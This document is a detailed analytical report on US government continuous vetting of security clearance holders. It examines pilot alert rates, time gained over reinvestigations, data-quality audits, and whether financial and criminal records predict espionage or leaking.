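An alert that fails the second test, because the matter was already known, is still based on an accurate record, and the clearance holder may have reported the problem promptly, as the rules require. A high share of such alerts would be a good sign for self-reporting, though reviewing them would still take up analysts' time.

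Repeated checks can also flag the same matter more than once. An arrest may appear first in police records and later in court records, and an unpaid debt can turn up in every credit check until the person pays it. The department's lessons from the pilot included removing duplicate alerts and finding better ways to establish identity.

The third test, relevance, removes matters too minor to affect a clearance. The published counts do not separate the failed alerts by cause, although the causes call for different remedies. If 5,000 alerts named the wrong person, the matching would need improvement, whereas if they were duplicates, the software would only need to keep a record of what it had already found.

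The one-in-six figure is far lower than the beta test's, in which adjudicators found something new or interesting in about 80 percent of flagged cases, but the two figures count different things. The beta test counted whole cases, so a person with one new debt and four known ones was a success. Mirador's figures count each alert, so the same person could contribute one valid alert and four invalid ones. The beta test also gave adjudicators the results of a single round of checks, while Mirador kept checking the same people.

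Even so, the pilot produced 200 alerts for every case that ended in a revocation, condition or warning, and both an analyst and a supervisor had to review each alert.

### Valid alerts per year

The 0.36 percent of people with a valid alert can't serve as an annual rate, because it treats someone who joined in December 2016 in the same way as someone who joined in October 2014. A person-year, which is one person enrolled for one year, allows for the difference. If enrollment rose only at the dates GAO gives, the total is as follows:

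- 100,000 people from October 2014 to December 2015, or about 117,000 person-years.
- 225,000 people from December 2015 to December 2016, or 225,000 person-years.
- 500,000 people from December 2016 to February 2017, or about 83,000 person-years.

That makes about 425,000 person-years. The 2,064 valid alerts work out to 0.49 per 100 people a year, or roughly one for every 200 people.

Enrollment probably grew more gradually. The Federation of American Scientists (2015) reported in mid-2015 that the department was on track to reach 225,000 people by the end of that year and 500,000 by the end of 2016, so people were already being enrolled before those deadlines. If enrollment rose steadily between the two dates, the total would be about 635,000 person-years and the rate would fall to 0.32 valid alerts per 100 people a year. A fair estimate is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5.

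The estimate could still be too high or too low. A first check can catch problems that have built up over several years, so a new program may find more than it will later. But a source the system queried only once a year might not yet have returned anything on the 275,000 people added during 2016.

### Nine times the rate in 2026

The most recent published rate is about nine times the higher estimate for the pilot. In its report covering the end of 2025, the Performance Accountability Council stated that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled, or 4.5 a year.

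The number of people covered has also grown, to about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors as of fiscal year 2025, according to DCSA's *Mission Fact Sheet Personnel Vetting* (2025). At the council's rate, they would generate about 47,000 new actionable alerts a quarter, or 189,000 a year, compared with the pilot's 2,064 valid alerts in more than two years.

Federal workers are unlikely to have become nine times more prone to debt and arrest, and a change of definition is an obvious possible explanation for the increase. In its supplemental metrics, the Performance Accountability Council sorts alerts into "actionable" ones, which were not previously known, and "reported" ones, which the person or someone else had already disclosed. The council does not mention a separate test of relevance, so an alert about a trivial matter could count as actionable in 2026 even though it would have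 failed review in 2017.

This can explain only part of the difference. Even if all 12,400 of the pilot's alerts had counted, including duplicates and alerts about the wrong person, the rate would have been 2.9 per 100 people a year, still well below 4.5. The system must also be producing more alerts per person than it did during the pilot.

Added data sources are the most likely reason. Federal News Network reported that by September 2017 Payne was speaking of about 22 databases. Mirador had seven sources that February, although one source may include several databases. In March 2018, Payne told senators that ODNI required seven sources for continuous evaluation and described a longer-term plan to add others from within the department, the rest of the government and the public sector (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Open Hearing*, 2018).

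The timetable fits this explanation. Agencies had to enroll their national security workforce in a basic version of continuous vetting, with three kinds of record checks, by the end of September 2021, and had another year to move to the fuller version with seven, according to GAO. The number of alerts need not rise in proportion to the number of sources, because one good nationwide feed of arrests could add more alerts than several specialized databases combined.

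More frequent checks might have contributed a little. An annual check in December would miss a debt that someone runs up in March and pays off in August, but a monthly check would catch it. For most records, though, checking more often produces the same alert sooner and doesn't add another, unless the system reports the same matter twice.

The mix of people has changed too. In fiscal year 2024 agencies began to enroll workers in public trust positions that do not affect national security, such as jobs with access to sensitive personal or financial data. About a third of that group had been enrolled by the end of 2025. They can't account for much of the increase unless they have far more problems than clearance holders do, and they may not be in the count at all. The Performance Accountability Council labeled the alerts "NSS", apparently short for national security sensitive positions, in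 the metrics it issued with the 1.13 figure, but dropped the label in a later edition.

The figure of 4.5 alerts a year also does not mean that 4.5 percent of the workforce gets into trouble, because one person can have several alerts. In the pilot, 1,816 people accounted for 2,064 valid alerts, and a system with more overlapping sources could easily generate several from a single arrest.

It is harder to judge how serious the alerts are, because the council publishes their volume but not the decisions that follow. If 4.7 percent of them ended in a revocation, condition or warning, as in the pilot's finished cases, the program would produce nearly 9,000 such decisions a year. The number could be far lower if the extra alerts are mostly minor. Still, many alerts need more than a quick look. In the spring of 2026, the number waiting for further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single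 quarter.

Contractors have about 948,000 employees in the continuous vetting program, roughly a quarter of the total, according to ExecutiveGov. At a meeting of a government-industry advisory committee, industry representatives pressed DCSA for figures on the types of alerts the program generates, ClearanceJobs reported. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the same committee in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions or programs. A DCSA official replied that the agency was collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts.

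### The State Department's pilot

The State Department began a smaller pilot in January 2015. It first tested the coverage and reliability of public records bought from a commercial provider by comparing them with the personnel security files of about 8,600 people.

State found that public records could reach beyond the traditional scope of an investigation. However, their quality varied and some jurisdictions did not take part, so a clean result might only mean that the relevant county supplied no records. Defense officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in written answers that many jurisdictions did not send their criminal records to state repositories or to the national law enforcement network. They suggested that legislation requiring jurisdictions to report could help.

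In 2016 State extended the pilot to all its employees in positions that required the most thorough investigation, the type used for Top Secret access. It also shifted its focus from the usefulness of the records to the alerts themselves. A team checked whether each piece of information was new, accurate and relevant, criteria similar to the Defense Department's three tests.

State officials told GAO that, as of March 2017, the department had not revoked any clearances because of the pilot. By April it had spent about $2.4 million on contracts and staff, about a third of it from ODNI.

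At the Defense Department's rate of one revocation per 10,400 people, a group of 8,600 would have about one, so finding none is unsurprising. The absence of revocations would mean more if State had checked many times that number after the expansion in 2016. GAO's public report omits some details of the pilot because State considered them sensitive, and it gives neither the size of the larger group nor the number of alerts.

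The cost per person is uncertain for the same reason. If the $2.4 million had covered only the first 8,600 people, the cost would have been about $280 each. The later expansion must have lowered that figure.

### Intelligence agencies and ODNI's system

Very little is public about continuous evaluation at intelligence agencies. According to ODNI officials, only ODNI and the Defense and State Departments had piloted it by February 2017. That suggests the CIA, for example, had not run a separate pilot that ODNI recognized, although an agency could have run internal checks under another name.

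ODNI was late in building a system that other agencies could use. The Federation of American Scientists reported that ODNI had missed a December 2014 milestone for covering the most sensitive Top Secret positions. The revised goal was to cover part of the Top Secret workforce by the end of fiscal year 2016. GAO examined the program in 2017 but had to omit some information from its public report because ODNI considered it sensitive.

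In a written statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence in March 2018, ODNI official Brian Dunbar said the system had reached initial capability on the government's classified network and was running checks. ODNI hoped to have it in full operation for every executive branch agency that year. Dunbar did not say how many alerts, valid or otherwise, the system had produced or how many clearances had been lost.

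ODNI still runs the system. According to GAO, agencies now get continuous vetting either from DCSA, which uses Mirador, or from ODNI. The Performance Accountability Council's quarterly alert figures cover only DCSA's service. Results from ODNI's system and from any separate checks by intelligence agencies remain unpublished.

There may be a security reason for some of this. ODNI told senators who asked that it had put a handling restriction on its latest report on clearance decisions because the report contained more detail than earlier ones and the data could help adversaries. A table showing which sources most often flag people would help someone trying to avoid those sources. A bare count of revocations seems less likely to help, and Payne gave one for the Defense Department's pilot in 2017.

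Because of the secrecy, the public lacks results for the group where they would be most relevant. Intelligence officers handle some of the government's most closely held secrets, and many of them take polygraph tests and undergo stricter screening than most of the people in the Defense Department's pilot. The public evidence doesn't show whether records checks would find fewer problems among these officers, because the screening has already removed people with obvious ones, or more, because the officers may have stronger reasons to conceal them.

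### Six years to agree on three measures

In 2017 the government had no agreed way to judge whether continuous evaluation worked. GAO found that ODNI had begun the first phase across the executive branch in October 2016 without giving agencies performance measures. Officials had talked to the Defense Department about what to collect, including the number of false positives and the resources needed to handle the workload. By August 2017 they had a draft list for that fiscal year.

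GAO made six recommendations. ODNI quickly addressed the first two, issuing a formal directive in January 2018 and implementation guidelines that March. Memorandums in 2020 and 2021 then set out how ODNI would monitor agencies, in part by having each one show that it was running the required checks.

The recommendation on performance measures took longest. According to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2021), about three-quarters of the eligible national security workforce was enrolled by March 2021, but ODNI had not assessed how well the program performed. ODNI officials said they would not act on the recommendation until the program was fully in place.

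GAO suggested that Congress step in. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that required measures for personnel vetting, including continuous vetting, by June 2023. ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management issued them that November. GAO lists three for continuous vetting:

- the number and percentage of eligible people enrolled
- the number of new alerts
- the average time taken to resolve validated alerts

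GAO accepted these measures as clear, quantifiable and objective, and closed the recommendation. They are useful for running the program, but they don't show whether it finds the right people. An agency could enroll everyone, generate thousands of alerts and resolve them promptly even if nearly all were trivial or already known. The measures don't include the number of people who lose a clearance, any estimate of the problems the checks miss, or the number of false positives, which officials had discussed in 2017.

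In its other two recommendations, GAO asked ODNI to review its 195-day goal for reinvestigations and to work out what the program would cost agencies. GAO dropped the first recommendation once continuous vetting had replaced reinvestigations. In 2021 the office that supports the Performance Accountability Council advised agencies to base their cost estimates on the number of alerts they expected, and in 2022 it gave them a cost model. Agencies therefore had to forecast alerts for their budgets before they had a common measure of how many they were getting.

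### Unreliable data at seven agencies

In December 2025 GAO published an audit of the data that seven agencies had reported to ODNI for the third quarter of fiscal year 2024. It found that 63 percent of the 305 statistics it examined were inaccurate or missing. The seven agencies, which included DCSA, the Energy and Treasury Departments and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, were responsible for reporting on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

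The auditors recalculated most of the statistics from the agencies' records of individual cases and compared the results with the totals and averages the agencies had reported. This catches errors in arithmetic and definition but not wrong entries in the original records, so a figure that passed could still be incorrect.

Two of the statistics concerned continuous vetting. One was the average time to adjudicate an alert that had required investigation. Of the six agencies where the auditors could examine this statistic, four had not supplied it and two had reported inaccurate averages. The US Agency for International Development's average was off by nearly 10 percent, and the other agency's was off by 100 percent or more.

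The second statistic, which ODNI asks agencies to report, is the average time they take to remove someone's access after a validated alert that indicates an imminent threat. Six of the seven agencies had not supplied this figure. DCSA, which runs the largest continuous vetting service, told the auditors that its computer systems did not record it.

Agencies also disagreed about what to count. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency included continuous vetting decisions in its total of completed adjudications, although ODNI had instructed agencies to count only initial investigations and reinvestigations. It reported 839 completed Top Secret adjudications for contractors, but its case records supported 142.

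ODNI checked the submissions for anomalies and trends but left agencies responsible for their accuracy. Officials at most of the seven agencies said ODNI had given them no feedback on their data. ODNI told GAO that it lacked the infrastructure and expertise to conduct audits. Its officials also acknowledged that they did not use the data to assess progress toward goals, except for timeliness. The Performance Accountability Council has since said that ODNI will address the recommendations by strengthening its data practices and clarifying what agencies must do.

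GAO tested the two averages but not the number of alerts, so its audit neither supports nor contradicts the figure of 1.13 alerts per quarter. DCSA can presumably count the alerts its own system produces more easily than it can track what happens to them across a hundred agencies. But the count's accuracy still depends on whether alerts are correctly classified as new and actionable, and no outside auditor has published a check of those classifications.

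## Time gained: how much sooner problems come to light

Time gained is the interval between an alert and the person's next scheduled reinvestigation. Pratt, the hypothetical Navy planner, is due for reinvestigation in March 2023. If the software finds the tax lien in May 2017, the time gained is five years and ten months.

Officials often cite the time gained as evidence that the checks work. The published averages range from about a year and a half for Top Secret holders to seven years for Secret holders. Much of that gain comes from the length of the reinvestigation cycle and from who was in the program, not from how well the software performs.

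| Figure | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Defense pilot, published November 2017 (GAO) | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
| Payne, September 2017 (Federal News Network) | 6 years 4 months | About 1.5 years |
| DCSA estimate, 2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 7 years | 3 years |
| Half of the reinvestigation cycle | 5 years | 2.5 years, or 3 on a six-year cycle |

GAO's averages cover the whole pilot. Payne, whose agency managed the program, was talking about the 48 people who had lost their clearances, according to Federal News Network. The two sets of figures are nearly the same, although serious cases might have surfaced sooner or later than minor ones.

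The 2026 estimate covers slightly different groups. The Performance Accountability Council gives it for "moderate-risk" positions, which include those with Secret clearances, and "high-risk" positions, which include those with Top Secret. The Council doesn't explain how DCSA worked out either number.

### What the calendar predicts

Suppose problems arise evenly over a ten-year cycle and the software catches each one immediately. A problem in the first month comes to light almost ten years sooner, and one in the last month at most a month sooner. The average gain is half the cycle, which is five years here and two and a half years for a five-year cycle.

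The quality of the checks hardly affects this average. Software that found only one problem in ten would still show a gain of five years if those problems were spread evenly over the cycle, because the average excludes the problems it missed. Running a database query only once a year would lower the average by six months at most, because the query would find a new record about six months late.

The time gained in a single case also depends on when the record was filed. If the tax authorities had filed Pratt's lien in April 2022 and the software had found it just as quickly, the time gained would have been ten months.

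The estimate of three years for high-risk positions is half of a six-year cycle, which is the average expected if problems arise evenly between reinvestigations. Top Secret clearances were in practice on a six-year cycle from January 2017, according to DCSA's *CE Deferment FAQ* (2020). The other reported averages are further from half the cycle and need another explanation.

### Why the Secret figures are higher

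The pilot's entry rule could account for all of the 6 years 7 months that GAO reports for Secret holders. The pilot admitted only people who had signed the March 2010 questionnaire or a later version, so a Secret holder with an alert in February 2017 had signed no more than seven years earlier and had at least three years left before the next reinvestigation. If signing dates were spread evenly over those seven years, the average time left would be about six and a half years.

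Staff turnover has a similar effect and may help explain the estimate of seven years in 2026. If every Secret holder left after six years, alerts would come on average three years into the cycle, seven years before its end.

The calculated gain is too large for people who would have left before their next reinvestigation. If a soldier gets a Secret clearance at the start of a four-year enlistment and has an alert after two years, the calculated gain is eight years, but the soldier would have left in two. In the pilot, more than a quarter of the finished cases ended because the person had left or no longer needed access.

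For Top Secret holders, the average time gained in the pilot was about a year less than the two and a half years expected from a five-year reinvestigation cycle. The entry rule had little effect on them, since they would have signed a recent form anyway. The shortfall more likely comes from the backlog of old problems that a first check picks up. People late in their cycle have had more time to run up debts or get arrested, so they account for more of these first alerts. If problems arise steadily over the five years, these alerts would come an average of one year and eight months before the next reinvestigation is due.

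This can't be the full explanation, because the same effect would have lowered the Secret average to well under six years. The department may also have enrolled many Top Secret holders who were close to their next reinvestigation, or counted those who were overdue as a gain of zero. GAO doesn't describe the method.

### Would someone have reported the problem?

The time between an alert and the next reinvestigation overstates the time gained if the clearance holder had already reported the problem. Clearance holders have a duty to report their own problems, and many do. According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA counted 19,000 alerts on 14,000 contractor employees during part of fiscal year 2021, and 8,000 of those employees had not reported the issue beforehand. The other 6,000 apparently had, so their alerts gained no time.

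The Defense pilot excluded matters already known when the alert arrived, but it couldn't exclude those that the person, a supervisor or the police would have reported a week later.

In October 2021, William Lietzau, then DCSA's director, gave reporters an example of how large this error can be. An alert had identified a fugitive warrant for attempted murder and felonious assault over an incident the previous day, and DCSA's coordination with law enforcement led to an arrest, according to Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program*. Lietzau stressed that the alert came five and a half years before the next reinvestigation. Federal Times' *All DOD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) reports that the department might otherwise not have known for another half-decade.

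That seems very unlikely. The police already wanted this person, and someone jailed for attempted murder would miss work, so the department would probably have found out within days or weeks. Learning a few days sooner can matter a great deal with a violent suspect, but it is a much smaller gain than five and a half years.

An unpaid tax bill is a better case for the measure. Pratt could keep the lien secret for years, and nobody at work would have a reason to ask about it.

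Defense officials also told GAO they expected people to report more of their own problems once enrolled. If so, the program would bring some problems to light sooner without an alert, and the published averages would not include that benefit.

### Would the reinvestigation have come on time and found it?

Many reinvestigations were late, so the published figures can also be too low. Agencies were supposed to finish the fastest 90 percent of their reinvestigations within 195 days. In fiscal year 2012, 84 percent of the agencies GAO reviewed met that goal in at least three of the four quarters, but by 2016 only 22 percent did. If Pratt's reinvestigation had started on schedule in March 2023 and taken roughly seven months, the average for the fastest 90 percent in 2016, the result would have come in October.

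Delays of this kind date back to at least 1999, when more than 600,000 cases were waiting for reinvestigation, according to GAO's *Inadequate Personnel Security Investigations Pose National Security Risks*.

The ten-year schedule for Secret holders was a kind of delay. Federal standards adopted in 2012 called for reinvestigating some clearance holders more often, which the Defense Department expected to cost about $1.8 billion over five years. An official job aid from March 2017 described both the ten-year Secret cycle and the six-year Top Secret cycle as extensions due to the backlog, according to *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, an article on the ClearedJobs trade blog. If the government had reinvestigated Secret holders every five years, continuous evaluation could not have found their problems an average of more than six years sooner.

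The comparison with routine reinvestigations became hypothetical in 2026, when DCSA stopped offering them. Contractor employees still have to update their questionnaire every five years, according to DCSA (2026), so an honest Secret holder would disclose a problem within that time even if the software missed it. The Energy Department now reinvestigates only when it can't resolve an alert or a self-report, according to minutes from NISPPAC (2026), a government-industry committee on contractor security.

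Even an on-time reinvestigation could have missed the problem. In its 1999 audit, GAO reviewed 530 security investigations and found that in 16 percent of them investigators had not pursued issues such as criminal history, drug use or financial trouble. If investigators had overlooked Pratt's lien in 2023, it might have stayed hidden for another ten years. Defense officials told GAO that reinvestigations used the same record checks as continuous evaluation, so such an oversight is less likely when the problem appears in a database.

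Other problems would have been over by then. If Pratt paid off the debt in 2019, a reinvestigation in 2023 would find an old lien and a clean account. The early alert would still have been somewhat useful, because the Navy would have known about the debt while the debt could put pressure on Pratt.

Reinvestigations also find problems that automated checks don't. State Department officials told GAO that without reinvestigations they would miss state and local police records that were not yet automated. When an agency drops reinvestigations, the problems in those records come to light later or not at all. The published averages cover only problems that the software found, so they don't account for these delayed or missed problems.

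In 2016, PERSEREC directly compared several strategies based on automated checks with traditional reinvestigations. Some of the automated strategies detected issues sooner and at lower cost, according to GAO, which doesn't report how much sooner.

### From the event to the record

Time gained is measured from the alert, which comes after the problem began. Three delays separate the event from a decision about the clearance: the time it takes for the event to produce a record, for the software to find that record, and for officials to act on the alert.

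The first of these depends mostly on the type of problem. Pratt stopped paying taxes two years before the lien, and no public record showed the debt during that time. Ordinary debts take months to show up. *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, also from ClearedJobs, says a typical debt alert concerns someone with over $20,000 in debts more than 120 days past due. Such an alert comes at least four months after the missed payments began, and the person may have been short of money for much longer.

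A crime can produce a record almost immediately, as with the warrant for attempted murder. But if a county doesn't send its records to a state or national database, a national search may never find the arrest. Searching more often won't find a record that doesn't exist yet or is somewhere the software doesn't search.

### From the record to the alert

The Defense pilot's queries ran at intervals from a day to a year. If records appear at random times, the average wait is half the interval, which is half a day for a daily query, about two weeks for a monthly one, six weeks for a quarterly one and six months for an annual one.

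Agencies can shorten this wait by having the data owner notify them. The FBI's Rap Back service does this for arrests, alerting an agency when new criminal activity matches fingerprints already on file. DCSA is extending it to contractor employees in phases, according to NISPPAC. The first phase covers people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, and the second goes back to June 2010. Everyone else comes last, partly because DCSA is still looking for ways to limit the cost to companies.

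Waiting to enroll someone can also delay detection. Lietzau's other example was a terrorism alert in January 2021 that came three days after the person entered the program. If the record was already months old, the government had lost those months before the first check.

### From the alert to a decision

This delay is now the most visible one. From April to June 2026, alert cases waiting for further investigation at DCSA rose from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council. DCSA's total pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. The council attributes the growth partly to the alerts and partly to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

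The council doesn't publish how many alert cases DCSA closes each quarter, so the expected wait is unknown. If DCSA closed 9,000 a quarter, for example, clearing 27,000 cases would take nine months. In its main report for the same quarter, the council calls the increase in inventory "concerning" and says DCSA is considering how to limit the resulting delays.

In 2017 the government's main investigating bureau told GAO that continuous evaluation would add to its workload. The government has since dropped routine reinvestigations, but the queue of alerts still tripled in three months.

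Clearing one queue can also lengthen the next. According to NISPPAC, DCSA had finished so many investigations by March 2026 that 12,000 cases were backed up in adjudication. Most of these were not alert cases, but alerts that need a formal decision also take adjudicators' time.

Department of Homeland Security components took between 15 and 71 days on average to adjudicate an alert, according to slides from the March meeting. In September the department reported an average review time of 13 days (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). That average covered more than 500,000 alerts in a quarter, 92 percent of them low-risk. The March slides show only about 15,000 alerts, so the department probably counted something different in September, and the shorter time may not mean that serious cases moved faster.

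A difficult case can take more than a year. The Energy Department's reinvestigations of contractor employees with Top Secret clearances averaged as much as 387 days in one month of 2025, even without the slowest tenth. An official linked the long times to the department's practice of reinvestigating only after an alert or other questionable information. The averages cover few cases, with only 14 decisions in December, and some cases may have been left over from the old schedule.

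Part of the delay comes from a legal review that protects contractor employees. Before the government can revoke an employee's clearance, lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals review the written statement of reasons. They finish 95 percent of these reviews in under 45 days. In the year before the March meeting, they reviewed 1,024 statements and rejected 90 (about one in eleven) that were factually or legally inaccurate and would otherwise have been sent out.

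For contractors, the delay causes problems even when the alert leads to no action. LaToya Coleman of MANTECH told the committee in September that unresolved alerts were holding up moves to new jobs. Coleman also asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve companies' own security officers in resolving alerts. DCSA replied that it had trouble reaching some of the people concerned. Company security officers could presumably reach them at work.

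Meanwhile, a person who really is a risk may keep their access. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the Homeland Security inspector general found such cases. Department officials disputed the finding, saying it was "simply incorrect" to suggest that the employees had gone years without appropriate vetting. The concerns may not have come from automated alerts, but an alert also doesn't help if officials leave it in a queue.

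### Time before any harm

Time gained runs from the alert to a date on the government's calendar. It has no connection to when a person does damage.

An alert that gains more time does not necessarily prevent more harm. Suppose a Secret holder passes an investigation in January 2020, with the next due in January 2030. They copy classified files for a foreign government in March 2020 and trigger a debt alert in January 2022. The alert gains eight years but comes almost two years after the copying. A second person triggers an alert one month before their reinvestigation is due and loses access a week later, just before they would have sold their first document. This alert gains only one month but prevents all of the harm.

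An average would count the first case as 96 times as valuable as the second. Such cases are plausible, since some known leakers acted within months of getting access. The published averages don't use the date of each person's first theft or disclosure, which researchers would need to find out whether alerts come early enough. That date is usually known only for people who have been caught.

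## Predictive validity: whether flagged problems go with spying or leaking

Predictive validity is how well a flag separates people who later spy or leak from people who don't. Suppose a records check would flag 30 of every 100 future spies. If it also flags 30 of every 100 loyal employees, a flag doesn't help predict who will spy. If it flags only 3 of every 100 loyal employees, flags are ten times as common among future spies.

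The main public studies of American spies give rough estimates of the first number but none of the second. The pilots' published results include no confirmed case of spying or leaking, but the pilots were too small for that to mean much.

### The argument for the checks

The case for using records checks against spies and leakers has three premises:

1. Debts, arrests and similar troubles are more common among people who betray secrets than among their colleagues.
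2. These troubles appear in records before the betrayal.
3. Officials who act on the records can prevent the betrayal.

All three have to be true. If loyal supply planners have tax liens as often as disloyal ones, Pratt's lien is no reason for suspicion. If Pratt had started selling documents in 2016, a lien filed in April 2017 would have come too late to prevent it. And if the Navy had learned of the lien in time and only told Pratt to set up a payment plan, Pratt might have sold the documents anyway.

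Herbig and colleagues write that PERSEREC made finance and credit one of its program areas in 1989 because money had been the most common motive for espionage over the previous decade. Most of the early projects that led to ACES dealt with credit reports, cash transactions and other financial records.

### Money and debt among known spies

The largest of the studies comes from the lead author of the ACES history. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used published sources to code the lives of 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offenses. The offenses include leaks, economic espionage and export violations as well as classic spying for a foreign government. This table shows the only or main motive of the people in each period:

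| Began spying | People | Money | Divided loyalties | Disgruntlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 44% | 22% | 17% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 63% | 18% | 7% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 37% | 35% | 15% |

Money was the most common motive in every period, but since 1990 loyalty to another country or cause has been nearly as common. Of the 67 people in the period since 1990, 37 (55 percent) had money among their motives. Herbig's figure of 28 percent for the same period is money's share of all the motives recorded, and many people had several.

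Credit reports show debt but not a desire for money. Herbig found that 68 of the 209 people, or 33 percent, reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. Herbig also counted 22 people as financially irresponsible and 20 as having marital problems. In 16 cases an immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the decision to spy. Herbig notes that much of the information on personal crises is missing, so the true numbers could be higher.

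A second PERSEREC study, *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), found less debt among 83 people who took Defense Department information or other resources without permission. All were arrested after November 1985 and had been convicted or pleaded guilty by the end of 2017. Two researchers separately coded the public information on each person, and a third settled any disagreements.

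Money was again the most common motive, shared by 40 people. Only 21 of the 83 (25 percent) had done anything before their arrest that matched the financial guideline for clearances, and only nine had been unable or unwilling to pay their debts. Jaros and colleagues concluded that the financial motive appeared to come from greed rather than debt. Twenty-five people matched the guideline on criminal conduct, 12 matched the one on alcohol, and 12 matched the one on drugs.

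Between a tenth and a third of known offenders had debt trouble, depending on the definition. The two groups overlap, so the second study isn't an independent check on the first. Both studies may also undercount debt trouble, because the researchers relied on public sources such as news stories and court papers, which may omit debts that a credit check could have found.

Both studies are mostly about spies and provide little evidence about leakers. Jaros and colleagues identified the actual or intended recipients in 71 cases. The recipient was foreign in 63 of them and a journalist in only three. According to an essay on the CIA website, leaking was not a leading threat in 2003 but has become more important since. Ideology, which includes opposition to a government policy, motivated 25 of the 83 people, and someone who leaks for that reason may have good credit.

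### The missing comparison group

Neither study includes loyal clearance holders. Herbig compares spies from different periods, and Jaros and colleagues describe a single group of offenders. To test the first premise, researchers would also need to know how many loyal clearance holders had the same problems.

The predictive value of Herbig's 33 percent depends on how common debt trouble is among comparable loyal employees. If 3 percent of them have trouble with debt in any six-month period, it is 11 times as common among spies. If 11 percent do, it is three times as common among spies, and if 33 percent do, debt has no predictive value.

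The pilots are a poor source for the missing figure, because they counted records of all kinds that crossed a software threshold, while Herbig's coders counted published reports of debt trouble. The pilots also disagree with each other: the beta test of 2004 and 2005 flagged 3 percent of clearance holders, which would make the ratio 11, while the Army pilot flagged about 22 percent, which would make it 1.5.

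The comparison group would also have to resemble the spies. Of the 83 people in the exfiltration study, 79 were men, 44 were in the military and 54 were under 40 when they began. Young men get arrested more often than the rest of the workforce. If researchers compared these 83 people with all clearance holders, arrests could seem to predict spying when they mainly reflected age and sex.

Two other biases make financial trouble look more predictive than it is. Reporters and prosecutors examine a convicted spy's finances closely, but nobody does the same for a loyal colleague. Both studies also include only people who were caught. If investigators find spies partly by following money, spies with unusual finances will be overrepresented.

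Before granting clearances, the government turned away some applicants with heavy debts or criminal records, possibly including some who would have become spies. Debt could therefore predict spying better among all applicants than it seems to among people who got a clearance. That would be a reason to check applicants' credit, but it wouldn't show how much is gained by checking again after they are cleared.

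Famous cases can't show whether flagged problems predict spying or leaking. RAND's *Overdue Overhaul* (2019), a commentary that argues for more robust vetting, points out that the government had cleared several notorious insiders before they acted. That is true of anyone who abuses a clearance, so every such case will look like a failure of vetting, even if the person's records were spotless.

Researchers could run a better study by matching each of 60 convicted spies who held clearances with ten colleagues of the same age, sex, service and clearance level. They would reconstruct everyone's credit and criminal records as of the day before the spy's first theft. People who didn't know which were the spies would then apply the business rules to those records. If the rules flagged 33 percent of the spies, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance if they flagged 15 percent of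 the colleagues, but not if they flagged 28 percent.

Jaros and colleagues recommend part of this, suggesting that future studies use personnel files, investigative files and trial transcripts. Between 2005 and early 2007, PERSEREC researchers also studied how much real estate clearance holders normally owned, to recognize unexplained wealth. The ACES history mentions the project but not its results.

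Luckey, Stebbins and colleagues (2019) at the RAND Corporation reported the same shortage of data in *Assessing Continuous Evaluation Approaches for Insider Threats*. They reviewed the literature, interviewed more than a dozen experts, and found too little behavioral and technical data on real insiders to build an effective predictive tool. They described existing attempts as prone to false alarms and urged the government to share more of what it had learned from actual cases, including investigators' field notes and interrogation reports.

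### Before the theft or only before the arrest

The exfiltration study can't settle the second premise, which is about timing, because Jaros and colleagues coded what people did before their arrest, and the arrest often came long after the first theft. Of the 79 people whose dates are known, 47 had been active for more than two years when they were arrested, and 11 for more than ten. A debt from the year before the arrest might have appeared well after the thefts began.

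The same problem explains why all 83 people in the study matched the guideline on handling protected information and 82 matched the one on personal conduct. The theft itself counts as a match. Jaros and colleagues acknowledge that it is probably too late to intervene once someone has broken these rules.

Some financial warning signs result from the spying itself. Eight of the 83 people showed unexplained affluence, which usually appears after a spy gets paid. In 1996 the Defense Department's investigators began checking Treasury records of cash transactions above $10,000, partly because paid spies usually receive cash. Such a check can expose someone who is already spying but can't predict who will start. It would also reveal little in most recent cases, because 68 percent of the people who began after 1989 received no payment, according to Herbig.

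Foreign intelligence services also know about these checks. In the 1990s, PERSEREC compiled guidance on how these services coach their agents to keep their finances from exposing them.

Herbig's figures are better evidence on timing because they cover the six months before each person began. But Herbig used published accounts rather than databases. Debts can take months to appear in a database, and a loan from a relative may never appear in one.

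A late flag can still be useful. Forty-seven people stole for more than two years, and catching them even halfway through would have prevented a great deal of spying. Nobody has published a count of how many had records that would have triggered an alert during that time. Jaros and colleagues suggest that future research examine whether any of these people were investigated for a higher clearance after they had started stealing and, if so, how they passed. The answer would help show whether more frequent checks of similar records could have caught them.

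### What happens when officials act

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Taking away a person's access clearly makes it harder to steal more, but it doesn't erase what they already know. Ten people in the exfiltration study never carried anything out and deliberately memorized the information instead. Others passed on things they happened to remember long after they lost access.

Most alerts don't lead officials to take away access. In the Defense Department's large pilot, adjudicators closed about two-thirds of the finished cases in the person's favor. They would probably have done the same for a future spy with a moderate debt.

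Taking action against an employee can also make things worse. Jaros and colleagues found that 20 of the 83 people had experienced a setback at work, such as a demotion, a refused leave request or a revoked clearance, that contributed to their decision to steal. Thirteen people wanted revenge. Luckey and colleagues similarly report that insider incidents are more common around the time an employee leaves, and call the 30 days before and after the departure critical.

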